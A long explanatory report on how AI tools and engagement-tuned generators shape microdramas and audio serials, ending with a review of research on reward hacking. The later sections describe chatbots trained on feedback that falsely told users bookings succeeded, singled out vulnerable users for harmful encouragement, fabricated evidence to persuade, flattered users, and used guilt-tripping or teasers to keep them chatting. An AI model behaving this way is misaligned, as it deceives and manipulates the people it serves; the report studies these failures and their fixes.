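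Pocket FM, an audio-serial company, gives its writers a set of AI tools called CoPilot. Storyboard18's *Pocket FM leverages AI to become the 'Netflix of Audio'* (2025) reports that the tools can suggest more engaging episode endings, add drama between characters and turn narrative prose into dialogue. The company developed them by analysing thousands of hours of listener engagement data to learn what makes a storyline captivating in each genre. The article does not explain whether the company trained a model on the data or used the findings to instruct an existing one. In either case, past listeners' behaviour affects the advice writers get about where and how to end an episode.

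According to the company, shows made with these tools accounted for 10% of listening time in the United States and had earned $7 million there over the previous year, at a half to a third of the usual production cost. These figures do not show that the suggested endings hold listeners better. Cheaper production lets a company release more shows, and more shows will collect more listening time even if each is no better. Pocket FM was launching close to 1,000 pilots a month, so it could also keep the few that did well and drop the rest. Isolating the effect of the endings would take an A/B test.

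Mitchell's *Pocket FM taps OpenAI to power AI-native audio growth* (2026) reports that the company has since expanded its use of AI through a partnership that brings OpenAI's models into its writing and production tools, which serve more than 300,000 creators. Business Standard's *Pocket Entertainment crosses $500 mn ARR as business grows 70%* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the parent company credited AI-led growth in content creation, production and distribution for taking its annual recurring revenue past $500 million. If the 70% in the headline is growth over one year, annual recurring revenue was about $290 million in the autumn of 2025, and the $7 million from CoPilot shows was a small part of it. AI may have contributed more to the later growth, but the revenue total doesn't show how much came from better stories and how much from cheaper production, translation or advertising.

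The company presents the software as help for human writers. The Hollywood Reporter India's *A Story of Scale* describes its "Creative Co-Pilot" approach as a bet on amplifying creativity rather than replacing it. But Storyboard18 reports that some of the company's German shows contain more AI-written than human-written material, which makes the writer's role closer to an editor's.

Inkitt, an American company that began with an app for amateur novelists, connects reader data to microdramas more directly. In the announcement of a new AI-generated video app, Inkitt (2026) sets out the route a story takes:

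1. Authors upload manuscripts to the Inkitt app, which holds more than 400,000 stories.
2. A model called ReadRank analyses over 1,200 signals in readers' behaviour to predict which stories could become hits.
3. The most promising move to Galatea, a fiction app, where the company A/B tests them repeatedly.
4. The "most bingeable" become microdramas on CandyJar, where people watch 80 million episodes a month.

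The company says this process produces bestsellers at 40 times the success rate of traditional publishers, but the announcement does not define success or describe the comparison. It also does not list the 1,200 signals, but the word "bingeable" suggests that whether people continue a story counts for a lot in choosing what to film.

Randomized testing avoids the main weakness of the second-male-lead case, but repeated testing can make a lucky result look like an improvement. If 20 equally good endings each have a true continuation rate of 75%, and each is tested on 1,000 readers, the highest score will average about 77.5% through luck alone. A company that keeps the winner will believe it has gained two and a half points, though the ending is no better than the others. It can check by testing the winner again on new readers.

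Inkitt's announcement does not mention language models that revise a novel or write its sequel. But the journalist Vauhini Vara, in a Bloomberg Businessweek report on the company, considers a business that can detect readers' reactions in real time and quickly adapt the text with AI. Such a business, Vara writes, might conclude that literature should be "infinitely adaptable to a consumer's desires". The passage, reproduced by Longreads, describes where the technology leads, but does not document how any one novel changed.

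### Chan's model of the loop

Johnny Chan, a senior lecturer at the University of Auckland's business school, has modelled how these practices might reinforce one another, and summarizes the model for general readers in *Is China’s $7 Billion AI Microdrama Addiction Machine the Future of Hollywood?* (2026). In the model, viewing produces data that make recommendations more accurate. Episodes that hold attention get wider distribution, so producers copy their techniques. Higher engagement also brings in more revenue, which platforms spend on better recommendations and new series. All of this leads to more viewing, which produces more data.

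People normally stop watching because the novelty wears off, which psychologists call hedonic adaptation, or because the programme ends. Chan argues that microdramas weaken both limits. The next episode is always short and available, so a person may end up watching for half an hour by deciding thirty times to watch for one more minute.

This kind of loop doesn't have to grow without limit. In a simple example that is not from Chan's article, an improvement leads people to watch ten more minutes a day, and the resulting extra data, imitation and investment add another five. Those five add two and a half, and so on, until the total increase levels off at 20 minutes. If every ten minutes led to eleven more, viewing would keep rising until people ran out of time or money. The strength of the loop depends on how much each round adds, and boredom reduces that amount.

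Chan suggests that generative AI could supply new characters, settings and story ideas quickly enough for platforms to keep offering variations on a familiar formula before viewers lose interest. Chan calls this "still a hypothesis" that the research has not demonstrated experimentally, and says testing it will require real viewing data.

The evidence so far is mixed. Studios can produce the variations, since AI accounts for most new Chinese titles. But those titles drew only about 4% of plays in early 2026, and the writers in Cao and colleagues' study thought audiences were already tiring of formulas. A new actor's face and a new mansion may not make a story feel new if the plot is still about an heiress in disguise. A platform could test Chan's idea by giving some viewers a steady supply of new AI-made variations and others a slower one, then comparing how long each group takes to lose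 interest.

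## How can a generative model be tuned to keep viewers watching?

Chan's hypothesis requires a generator that makes more watchable stories as viewing data accumulate. Engineers know several ways to build one, from showing a language model old hits to retraining it on what viewers did. In the work published so far, the systems that write microdramas learn from scripts and other models' judgments, while the systems that learn from people's behaviour recommend videos, answer chat messages or make advertisements. Combining the two looks like ordinary engineering, and a company may already have done it without disclosing it.

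### Turning "keep watching" into a number

A generator needs a target. The simplest is a weighted sum of the four measures that platforms already track:

*J* = *w*₁*C* + *w*₂*N* + *w*₃*R* + *w*₄*P*

- *J* is the score to raise, averaged over viewers.
- *C* is the share of viewers who finish the episode.
- *N* is the share who finish it and start the next one.
- *R* is the share who come back after a set time, such as a day.
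- *P* is the average payment per viewer, in dollars.
- The weights *w*₁ to *w*₄ state how much the company values each of these.

Suppose two endings for the same episode do equally well on completion and payment. With ending A, 64% of viewers start the next episode and 20% return the next day. With ending B, the figures are 60% and 23%. If both weights are 1, these two terms add up to 0.84 for A and 0.83 for B, so the company keeps A. If it doubles the weight on returning, the same viewer behavior gives A 1.04 and B 1.06, so the company keeps B.

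Recommendation engineers already face this choice of weights. *GenRec* (2026), which describes a language model that ranks titles at Netflix, warns that training on raw viewing logs might make the model favour binge-watching over discovery, or immediate clicks over long-term retention. Its developers therefore use separate reward models to score past interactions, and give more weight in training to those that encourage members to return or to explore more of the catalogue. *HGenPush* (2026) reports that relying only on clicks led to clickbait in a push-notification system, so its developers also reward what people do in the app after the click. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that rewards for deeper sessions and new interests improved engagement and retention measures in A/B tests at Pinterest. All three systems choose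 among existing items rather than write new ones, but they show that large platforms can put a term like *R* into training.

Tuning is attractive for a serial because it can improve every episode ending at once, and small gains compound over the 59 steps of a 60-episode series. If 97% of each episode's audience goes on to the next, about 17% of the original viewers reach the last episode, compared with about 5% at a rate of 95%. At the higher rate, the average viewer also starts 28 episodes instead of 19, which is worth a great deal to an app that shows advertisements. Raising the rate from 95% to 97% at a single ending would increase the audience of each later episode by only about 2%. An editor might fix a few weak endings, but a change to the generator affects all 59 and could also make them worse.

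### From old scripts to live viewers

The methods in this table run from the least to the most direct use of audience behaviour. "Possible" means the technique could be applied to serials, whether or not a company is privately using it.

| Method | What it needs | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowing patterns from past hits | Successful scripts | A research system for microdramas |
| Rewriting for a judge model | Scoring criteria and a model to apply them | A research system for microdramas |
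| Picking the best of several drafts | A model that scores drafts | Research on short stories and comedy; a chat app with real users; possible for serials |
| Live tests | Several versions and many viewers | A/B tests on serial fiction and microdramas; automated bandits are possible |
| Fine-tuning on behaviour | Logs linking each text to what people did next | Chatbots with real users; possible for serials |
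| A version for each viewer | Viewing histories and cheap generation | Advertisements with real users; possible for serials |

### Borrowing patterns from past hits

In *One Sentence, One Drama*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns a one-sentence idea into a finished short drama with pictures, voices and music. They distilled 1,102 scripts that they call high-performing into 16,311 "beat cards". Each card records features of a beat such as its opening action, the purpose of its conflict and its closing image. The cards form a Pattern Bank, and 4,750 overlapping passages from the same scripts form a Logic Bank, which preserves the links between a character's motive, an action and its consequences.

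Suppose a user types "a janitor discovers that he owns the hospital". A language model expands this into a rough plot and lists what the plot lacks. It then searches the web for facts about medicine or law, the Logic Bank for believable motives, and the Pattern Bank for ways to open, reverse and close a scene. Before drafting, the system condenses its findings into abstract patterns so it can borrow structures without copying scenes.

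Like a trending list, a bank of hits contains no flops, so the software can't distinguish patterns that helped a script from those that appear in every script. A platform could fix this by including cards for flops as well as hits and attaching a continuation rate to each. The Pattern Bank would then depend on viewing data.

Retrieval can also make a long serial repetitive. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DraMaze*, tested two common search methods on a human-written microdrama. They identified by hand 27 events from episodes 1 to 20 that a writer would need for episodes 21 to 30. Each method could return 30 memories but found only 7 of these events. When a language model wrote the new episodes from the retrieved memories, it reused earlier patterns of cause and effect 23% of the time with one method and 17% with the other, compared with 7% when a person chose the memories and about 6%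 in the original script. The methods looked for past events that resembled the current scene or involved the same characters, so they tended to return solutions the story had already used. These results come from a single script, but in a separate test on five generated serials of 40 episodes, the model's ideas for what might happen next also became less varied after about episode 20.

DraMaze deals with the problem by planning backward from the outcome of the whole serial. It works out what must happen before that outcome, then repeats the step for each prerequisite. In the heiress plot, the heroine can take back the company only if a court accepts who she is, which requires a DNA test, which requires someone to have kept her baby hairbrush. Each episode must then set up, advance or complete one or more of these goals. While writing, the system retrieves the clues and events linked to the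 current goals, so a hairbrush from episode 3 can resurface in episode 35 even if the scenes have nothing else in common. To vary the plot, an earlier stage generates four possible next events at a time, keeps the best two, and sometimes rewrites the causal link in the top one.

In tests on 30 story ideas, DraMaze's 60-episode scripts repeated 14.6% of their three-step causal patterns, compared with 21.5% for the better of two rival systems. They scored 82.5 out of 100 for logic, compared with 74.0. All these scores came from a language model in the same Qwen family as the one that wrote the scripts. He and colleagues used no viewing data and aimed for coherence and variety rather than retention. However, a generator that keeps finding new ways to advance a plot would supply the variations that Chan's hypothesis requires.

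### Rewriting for a judge

Besides using retrieval, Shi and colleagues' system has three language models review each draft. A fourth settles their disagreements, and a reviser rewrites the faulty passages. A later review checks pacing. The system rewrites only the first clip if the opening hook is weak, the middle if there are too few twists, and only the last clip if the ending lacks suspense. The stated aim of rewriting the ending is to motivate people to keep watching. The researchers noticed that repeated criticism made scripts safer and flatter, so the system keeps a list of the hooks and reversals it has cut and, at the end, restores those that still fit.

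They tested it on 50 story ideas, which produced about four hours of video. Three other language models scored the system an average of 4.26 for opening hooks and 3.75 for hooks at the end of scenes. Xiao Yun Que, a commercial tool from ByteDance, got 3.85 and 3.68. Without the story-writing module, the system's scores fell to 3.48 and 3.02. The module clearly improved the judges' scores, but the system's lead over ByteDance's tool on scene endings was only 0.07. Twenty people also rated the videos and preferred the new system overall. None of these tests measured whether viewers went on to watch another episode.

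The method needs no audience at all, which makes it cheap, but it is only as good as the judge. Sui and colleagues give a reason for doubt. On EQ-Bench, a widely used test of creative writing, the judge model gave stories by ten leading language models an average of 81.9 and stories from *The New Yorker* 78.6. Sui and colleagues argue that the scoring criteria leave out tension, and they propose a way to measure it without asking for a model's opinion:

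1. Show a language model the story up to a given sentence.
2. Have it write 100 separate guesses at how the story will end.
3. Have another model compare each guess with what actually happens.
4. Record the share of guesses that are wrong, then move on to the next sentence.

If 85 of the 100 guesses are wrong, the score at that point is 0.85. Averaged over whole stories, the *New Yorker* fiction scored 0.765 and the language models' stories 0.630. The gap was much wider in the last fifth of the story, where the scores were 0.607 and 0.215, meaning nearly four out of five guesses about the models' stories were right. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 first wrote a detailed scene plan based on a professional story, its score for the last fifth rose from 0.137 to 0.340. In a small check, five expert readers rated the tension of six generated stories, and their ranking broadly agreed with the metric's.

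The score measures unpredictability, not suspense as Ely and colleagues define it. When the DNA envelope is half open and the odds are even, about half the guesses will be right, so the score is about 0.5. A story in which the heroine turns out to be a ghost for no reason could score close to 1. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that an incoherent story can be unpredictable, and recommend using the score alongside other metrics. A company that rewrote scripts only to raise this score would be rewarding arbitrary twists.

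Language models tend to raise the stakes when they continue a drama, even without being tuned for retention. *DramaBench* (Ma, Huang and Lin, 2025) had eight models continue 1,103 short English drama scripts. The models escalated the main conflict in 79.1% of the continuations and dropped it in only 1.5%. They introduced or developed a secondary conflict in 75.6%, a group that overlaps with the first. One of the eight models labelled the continuations, and its agreement with human experts on conflict was moderate (0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Without knowing how often human writers escalate the same scripts, we cannot say whether the models do so unusually often.

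DramaBench also shows how a scoring rule can favor one view of how serials should be written. A continuation earns two points for escalating the conflict or adding a twist, one for delaying the resolution, and none for resolving the conflict. It loses five for abandoning the conflict. This rule is reasonable for the middle of a series, but a generator tuned on it for all 60 episodes would never be rewarded for finishing the story.

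### Picking the best of several drafts

A cheaper way to use a scoring model is to write several drafts and keep the best, because nobody has to retrain the writer. Li, Kapadia and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Readerly Dynamics*, use this method to make suspense in generated stories rise and fall as it does in human ones. Two of the four researchers work at Netflix. Their system writes a story one passage at a time:

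1. A small model trained on human-written stories predicts how suspenseful the next passage should be, from 0 to 100.
2. A larger model writes six versions of the passage, with that target in its instructions.
3. A third model estimates the suspense in each version.
4. The system keeps the version closest to the target and moves on.

If the target is 40 and the versions score 35, 60 and 90, the system keeps the one that scores 35, so it can keep a quiet scene after a climax. A platform interested only in continued viewing could use the same system to select every ending for how likely it is to make viewers start the next episode.

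The suspense dataset held 1,733 human-written stories, with 220 kept for testing. A language model scored the suspense. The method brought the rise and fall of suspense or humour 12% to 35% closer to that of the human originals, mostly without making the stories less coherent. Showing the writer model an example story hardly helped. Training it directly on human stories sometimes helped, but reduced coherence by up to 30%.

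Human readers' judgments partly supported the scoring model. When its scores for two continuations differed widely, a majority of five readers agreed with the model about which was closer to the human original in 82.5% of pairs for suspense and 72.2% for humour. Score differences of less than 10 points meant little. Readers disagreed so much that Li and colleagues decided against a full human comparison of the methods, and they also used no viewing data.

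The company behind Chai, an app where people talk to artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters, had already tried the technique on real users. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a chatbot that wrote four possible replies to each message and a reward model that chose which one the user saw. To train the reward model, the researchers took labels from the app's logs instead of paying people to rate replies. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote back and as unengaging if the conversation ended there.

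With 12 million training examples, the reward model made conversations 51% longer than they were with the same chatbot alone. Choosing from 16 replies instead of 4 added about 14% more. The researchers then compared three reward models on new users over 30 days. Some users had pressed a button to get a different reply, which provided a second label indicating dissatisfaction. The changes below are relative to the chatbot without a reward model.

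| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Return rate at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative gains. If 10% of users would have returned anyway, a 30.3% improvement raises that to about 13%. Each gain in the return rate has a margin of error of about 4.5 points.

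Predicting whether the user would continue produced the longest conversations and the smallest gain in returns. Avoiding replies that annoyed people produced twice that gain but barely lengthened conversations. If serials work the same way, a generator tuned only on next-episode starts will increase those starts the most but miss much of the available gain in return rates. The comparison is loose because chat users take part in the story and viewers do not. The company also ran the tests itself, on a chatbot that is very weak by current standards, and the paper still has placeholders where some results should be.

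Irvine and colleagues also found that ten times as much training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while a reward model ten times as large added only 5. This favours companies with the most user data. The average user of a Chinese microdrama app watches for 26.9 hours a month, or about 1,000 episodes at a minute and a half each. The app can record whether the user continues after each episode, so about 12,000 users would generate 12 million examples in a month. These examples would be less useful than Chai's, though, if the app plays the next episode automatically.

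### Testing on live viewers

A live test measures what an audience does, which a scoring model can only predict. Inkitt and Chinese microdrama platforms, as described earlier, already run such tests.

An ordinary A/B test of two endings keeps sending half the viewers to the worse one until the test is over. A bandit algorithm changes the split as results come in. In a common version called Thompson sampling, the software keeps a range of plausible continuation rates for each ending. For every new viewer, it draws one value at random from each range and shows the ending with the higher value. The ranges are wide at first, so both endings get viewers. As results accumulate, the ranges narrow, and nearly every new viewer sees the better ending.

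Suppose 70% of viewers would continue after the first ending and 76% after the second, and 10,000 people watch. An even split would show 5,000 of them the first ending. After 1,000 viewers, typical results would imply about a 98% chance that the second ending is better at keeping viewers, so a bandit algorithm would show it to nearly everyone else.

Bandits work poorly without quick feedback. A viewer starts the next episode within seconds, but a 30-day return rate takes 30 days to measure, and by then the studio may have released another series. Irvine and colleagues call retention a challenging and expensive metric because of this delay. A bandit will therefore usually optimize for continuation, even at a company that cares more about return rates. Serials add a practical problem. Every version of episode 12 has to lead into the same episode 13, so a studio can easily move the cut a few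 seconds earlier or later but can't easily change who opens the envelope.

### Training the writer on behaviour

All the methods so far leave the writing model unchanged and select or correct its output. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so its first draft is already more like the versions that held people's attention.

The most detailed account comes from Meta, whose character chatbots run on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 generations of the model behind them. Paid annotators compare pairs of replies, and a reward model learns to give each reply a score *r* such that:

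probability that people prefer reply A to reply B = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*A − *r*B))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a one-point lead means 73%. Other models, trained on the logs, predict what users will do, including whether they will send another message within ten minutes. The team generates several replies to real users' messages, keeps those with high scores, and trains the chatbot to imitate them. Further training then makes the chatbot more likely to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Once the new version is live, its conversations supply data for the next one.

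In week-long A/B tests, seven of the eight versions released to the public improved on the baseline. The best gains were 8.8% in what the team calls engagement breadth and 19.4% in engagement depth. These results are strong, but they don't isolate the effect of training on continuation, because the annotators' preferences were the main signal and each new version also had fresh data and other changes. Nie and colleagues found users' behaviour noisy even after heavy filtering. Of the signals they tried, they kept only predicted continuation and predicted thumbs-up, and used them to select training examples. They regard using such signals in reinforcement learning, where a model improves by trial and error against a score, as an open research question.

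A studio could apply the same procedure to episodes, replacing "sent another message" with "started the next episode". Viewers who reach episode 40 are keen and will mostly continue whatever happens, so a naive reward model would score late episodes higher even if they were no better written. Comparing different endings of the same episode, shown to viewers at random, would avoid this. Meta's team took a similar precaution by filtering out pairs of replies that differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model wouldn't score replies on those features instead of quality.

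Developers also risk relying too heavily on the reward model's scores. Netflix engineers report in *GenPage* (2026), a paper on a model that builds members' homepages, that reinforcement learning steadily raised the reward. They call this result largely confirmatory because the same reward model was used for both training and scoring. They still planned to test that version on members. A rise in a serial generator's predicted continuation rate would likewise mean little until real viewers had seen the episodes.

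### A version for each viewer

Kuaishou, a video app that carries microdramas in China, has gone furthest towards generating video for individual viewers, though it does so for advertisements. *Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. A recommendation model uses a person's viewing history to predict a short code for what that person would like to see next. The code represents both content, such as baby care, and style, such as rhythm and atmosphere. A language model turns the code into instructions for each shot, and three AI agents plan the pictures, the sound and the effects. The system then learns from clicks, likes and purchases, and also from predictions of them, because real purchases are rare and slow to arrive.

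Its reward has a different shape from the weighted sum *J*:

reward = *F* − *λ*₁ · max(0, *τ*₁ − *Q*) − *λ*₂ · max(0, *τ*₂ − *A*)

*F* is user feedback, *Q* is the quality of the video and *A* is how well it matches the viewer's interests. The thresholds *τ*₁ and *τ*₂ are minimum standards, and *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set the penalties for missing them. Once a video meets both standards, only feedback counts. A serial platform that measured viewers' satisfaction could use the same design to maximize continuation while keeping satisfaction above a minimum.

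In A/B tests on a platform with more than 400 million daily users, the full system raised advertising revenue by up to 1.87% over a strong existing recommender. The new codes alone raised it by 0.90%, about half of that gain, when the system only chose among existing videos. Generating new videos added about one percentage point, which is modest in relative terms but valuable at that scale.

The system personalizes videos for groups of viewers with similar tastes, not for each individual. Making a video takes far longer than predicting a viewer's taste, so the system stores its videos and shows the same one to everyone whose code matches. If it has nothing suitable, it shows the closest match and queues a new video to be made.

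Cheng and colleagues designed the system so that it can also make ordinary videos, without product information. A serial would be much harder, because each episode has to fit all the earlier ones. Two versions at each of the 59 steps would create 2⁵⁹ routes through the story, or more than 500 quadrillion. A studio would have to merge the routes every few episodes, or keep the plot fixed and vary only things like the cast, the pace and where each episode stops. As the versions multiply, fewer people see each one, so the studio must rely more on a reward model's predictions and less on comparisons between groups of viewers.

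## What do models learn when audience response is the reward?

Training on audience response reinforces whatever raised the response, including tactics nobody asked for. Suppose a model drafts endings for a serial, and one draft in a hundred promises something the next episode won't deliver, such as the return of a dead character. Suppose also that 80% of viewers start the next episode after a false promise, compared with 64% after an honest ending. The company trains the model on the endings after which viewers kept watching, then repeats the process with the new model. Each round multiplies the odds of a false promise by 80/64, or 1.25. After 20 rounds nearly half the endings contain one, and after 30 rounds about nine in ten do.

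These numbers are invented, and they assume that viewers keep believing the false promises. But nobody in the example has to want those promises or even notice them. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that a model raises its measured score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. The evidence for it comes from chatbots, sales pitches, political messages and courtroom arguments rather than serials, and language models often played the audience.

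### Two users in a hundred

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played its users and rated its replies with the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot towards the replies these users liked and away from those they disliked, then repeated the cycle.

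In one setting, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking software returned an error that only the chatbot could see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through or to talk the user out of the trip. In a therapy-like setting, the chatbot learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal, because they gave higher ratings to encouraging replies. These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training.

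The researchers then made most of the therapy users sensible, so that only a minority rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when that minority was 2% of users, the chatbot learned to identify them from their background descriptions and give them that encouragement, while giving everyone else ordinary good advice. This version scored the same as the untrained model on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). An average over all users would also hide the harm.

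Williams and colleagues wrote the simulated users so that manipulating them would earn a reward. The experiment therefore shows that training can find susceptibility to manipulation where it exists, but not how common it is among real people. The split into two kinds of user is also too neat, because the same viewer might resist a tactic at one time and give in to it at another. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) reports that people's compliance changed with cues such as authority and urgency, and concludes that vulnerability is not necessarily a fixed trait.

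### Winning an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to compete for an audience by writing sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about news stories. Twenty simulated people, each with a different biography, compared two versions of a message, explained their thoughts and picked one. Each model trained on the winning versions and, in the variant shown below, also learned to predict the audience's comments. For each task, another language model then checked messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or news stories for false or misleading claims.

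| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Messages with false or misleading claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

False claims rose in five of the six cases. The largest rise was in Qwen's social media posts, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became both more popular and more accurate. The "14.0% rise in deceptive marketing" in the paper's summary comes from Llama's sales pitches, where the count rose only from about 23 to 27, which could easily be chance. El and Zou averaged three runs, but they repeated only the checking, not the training, so the runs don't show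 how much the results would vary if the models were retrained.

The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people only by traits such as age, education and income, misleading sales claims still rose by 18% on average and populist rhetoric by 19%. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell by about 6%.

In one part of the study, real people compared product descriptions from the trained and untrained Llama models and said which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost exactly the simulated figure. This is good evidence that training on a simulated audience can make a model's writing more appealing to real people, at least in what they say they would buy.

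### Later experiments

The closest study to a replication is stronger than the original. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had one model play the prosecutor in historical cases from London's Old Bailey court and another play the juror. They gave the prosecutor a fixed list of evidence, so they could count any claim that went beyond it as a fabrication. The prosecutor's reward was based almost entirely on the change in the juror's belief that the defendant should be convicted.

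Before training, the smallest model raised a stubborn juror's belief from 10% to about 59%. After 100 training steps, the juror's belief reached 96%, and the model's fabrications rose from about one per case to more than six. The trained model made fewer fabrications with a juror who began undecided. It fabricated something in 73% of those cases, compared with nearly all cases with the stubborn juror. If the same holds for stories, a company that trains on the viewers most likely to leave may get the most manipulative endings.

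Wei and colleagues found that logical argument was associated with larger shifts in belief, but so were misrepresentation and fabrication. The reward did not distinguish honest methods from dishonest ones. Training also made the model worse at recognizing its own fabrications when the researchers asked about them, so it was not always lying in the ordinary sense.

A similar effect appears in bargaining. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that training agents to maximize their own gains made them more deceptive, although the reward did not include deception and a second term kept the model close to its original behavior. By contrast, *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found no clear change after 50 steps of online training, where rewarding the business's interests raised the rate of deception by only two percentage points. Longer training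 might have increased deception, but the result does show that the effect is not automatic.

### What helps during training

Instructions don't reliably stop a model from using unacceptable tactics. Wei and colleagues gave the prosecutor definitions of acceptable and unacceptable tactics, which at first reduced the number of unacceptable ones by 6% in one model and 14% in another, but the improvement faded as training went on. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes correctly identified the forbidden tactics, then used them in its argument anyway. Training the model to spot fabrications made it almost perfect at that task but hardly changed how many unacceptable tactics it used.

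Changing the reward worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 for each kind of unacceptable tactic in a case, so using one raised the reward only if it shifted the juror's belief by more than 30 percentage points. Such tactics fell by 57% in one model and 55% in the other. But the shift in the juror's belief grew by only 27% and 26%, compared with about 76% and 132% when the researchers trained on persuasion alone with the ordinary prompt. Both results improved when training started from clean examples written by a stronger model. Tactics fell by 72% and 61%, and the shift grew by 31% and 49%.

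Coercive language was easier to remove than distortion. The same language model served as juror, penalty judge and final examiner, so part of the measured improvement may come from tactics it fails to detect.

Williams and colleagues had already found that using a model as a judge can make a problem harder to see. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the booking chatbot's training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead discouraged users from making them. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, barely reduced harmful encouragement in the therapy setting. It did improve scores on standard safety tests, which is arguably worse than having no effect, because the better scores could hide the remaining harm.

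### Answering a goodbye

Commercial chatbots already use some of these tactics. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six apps that offer AI friends or characters. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user, chatted for four exchanges and said goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye used manipulation to keep the user in the conversation. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies.

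The audit doesn't show whether tuning, developers' instructions or something else produced the replies, and De Freitas and colleagues leave the question open. Chai had the lowest share of the five companies, though it is the only one whose training on continued conversation this report has described. It may have changed its system since 2023, and the audit looked only at goodbyes. Still, if engagement training led directly to guilt-tripping, we would expect Chai's share to be high. On apps with many user-made characters, some of the clinginess could come from how people wrote the characters.

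The effect on users is much clearer. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults talked to an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six scripted replies. They could then leave or chat for up to ten more minutes. In another, 1,137 people read a similar exchange on an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Extra seconds | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
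|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| There is "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people talking longer than the neutral one, and enjoyment did not explain the difference. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations and found that three-quarters of the users had repeated that they wanted to leave. Many kept replying out of politeness.

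Some of the extra messages were complaints. People tend to push back when they feel someone is restricting their freedom, which psychologists call reactance. A third of those who continued after the arm-grabbing line reacted negatively, with replies such as "weirdo...". Anger helped to explain why people sent more messages but not why they stayed longer, which is consistent with people sending a quick retort before leaving. A reward based on the number of messages counts that retort the same as a friendly reply.

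Only 4% of those who continued after the withheld-information line reacted negatively. Readers said they were no more likely to abandon the app than after a neutral goodbye, even though they rated the line as more manipulative. If people act on these stated intentions, a company that trained its model on 30-day return rates would tend to drop the clingy lines and keep the withheld-information line.

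### How close is the teaser to a cliffhanger?

The "one more thing" line works much like a cut before a reveal. It raises a question when a person might stop, and curiosity keeps them going. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the teaser raised curiosity but not enjoyment, and it worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. Serials may also be able to keep viewers watching without first building a long relationship with them.

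The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over. The neutral reply closed the conversation, while the teaser opened a new topic that takes a message or two just to ask about. The American cliffhanger experiments had the same weakness when they compared an unfinished story with a finished one. A fairer test would compare the teaser with a reply that asked an ordinary question.

Cliffhangers also differ in kind from the chatbot's messages. The chatbot sends its message after the user has said they want to leave, whereas a cliffhanger comes at a set point for every viewer, including those who already planned to keep watching. People who choose a serial expect cliffhangers and may want them. Many chat users kept talking out of politeness, which has no obvious equivalent in video because nobody feels rude for closing one. In a finished serial, the next episode already contains the answer, but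 a chatbot can claim to have a secret before generating one.

That last difference shrinks when AI writes episodes on demand. A generator could end episode 12 on a mysterious phone call with no plan for who is calling. An app could also copy the timing by showing a clip of the next episode when someone tries to close it.

Teasers have also appeared in general-purpose chatbots. The news aggregator Particle.news reports that OpenAI updated one of ChatGPT's models so that fewer answers would end on phrases such as "you'll never believe". Users had complained that these were annoying and designed for engagement, and some said they had stopped using ChatGPT. The cause of the phrases is unclear, but the complaints suggest that users tire of teasers when many answers end with them.

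### When users approve

Rewarding what people say they like may not prevent these problems. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

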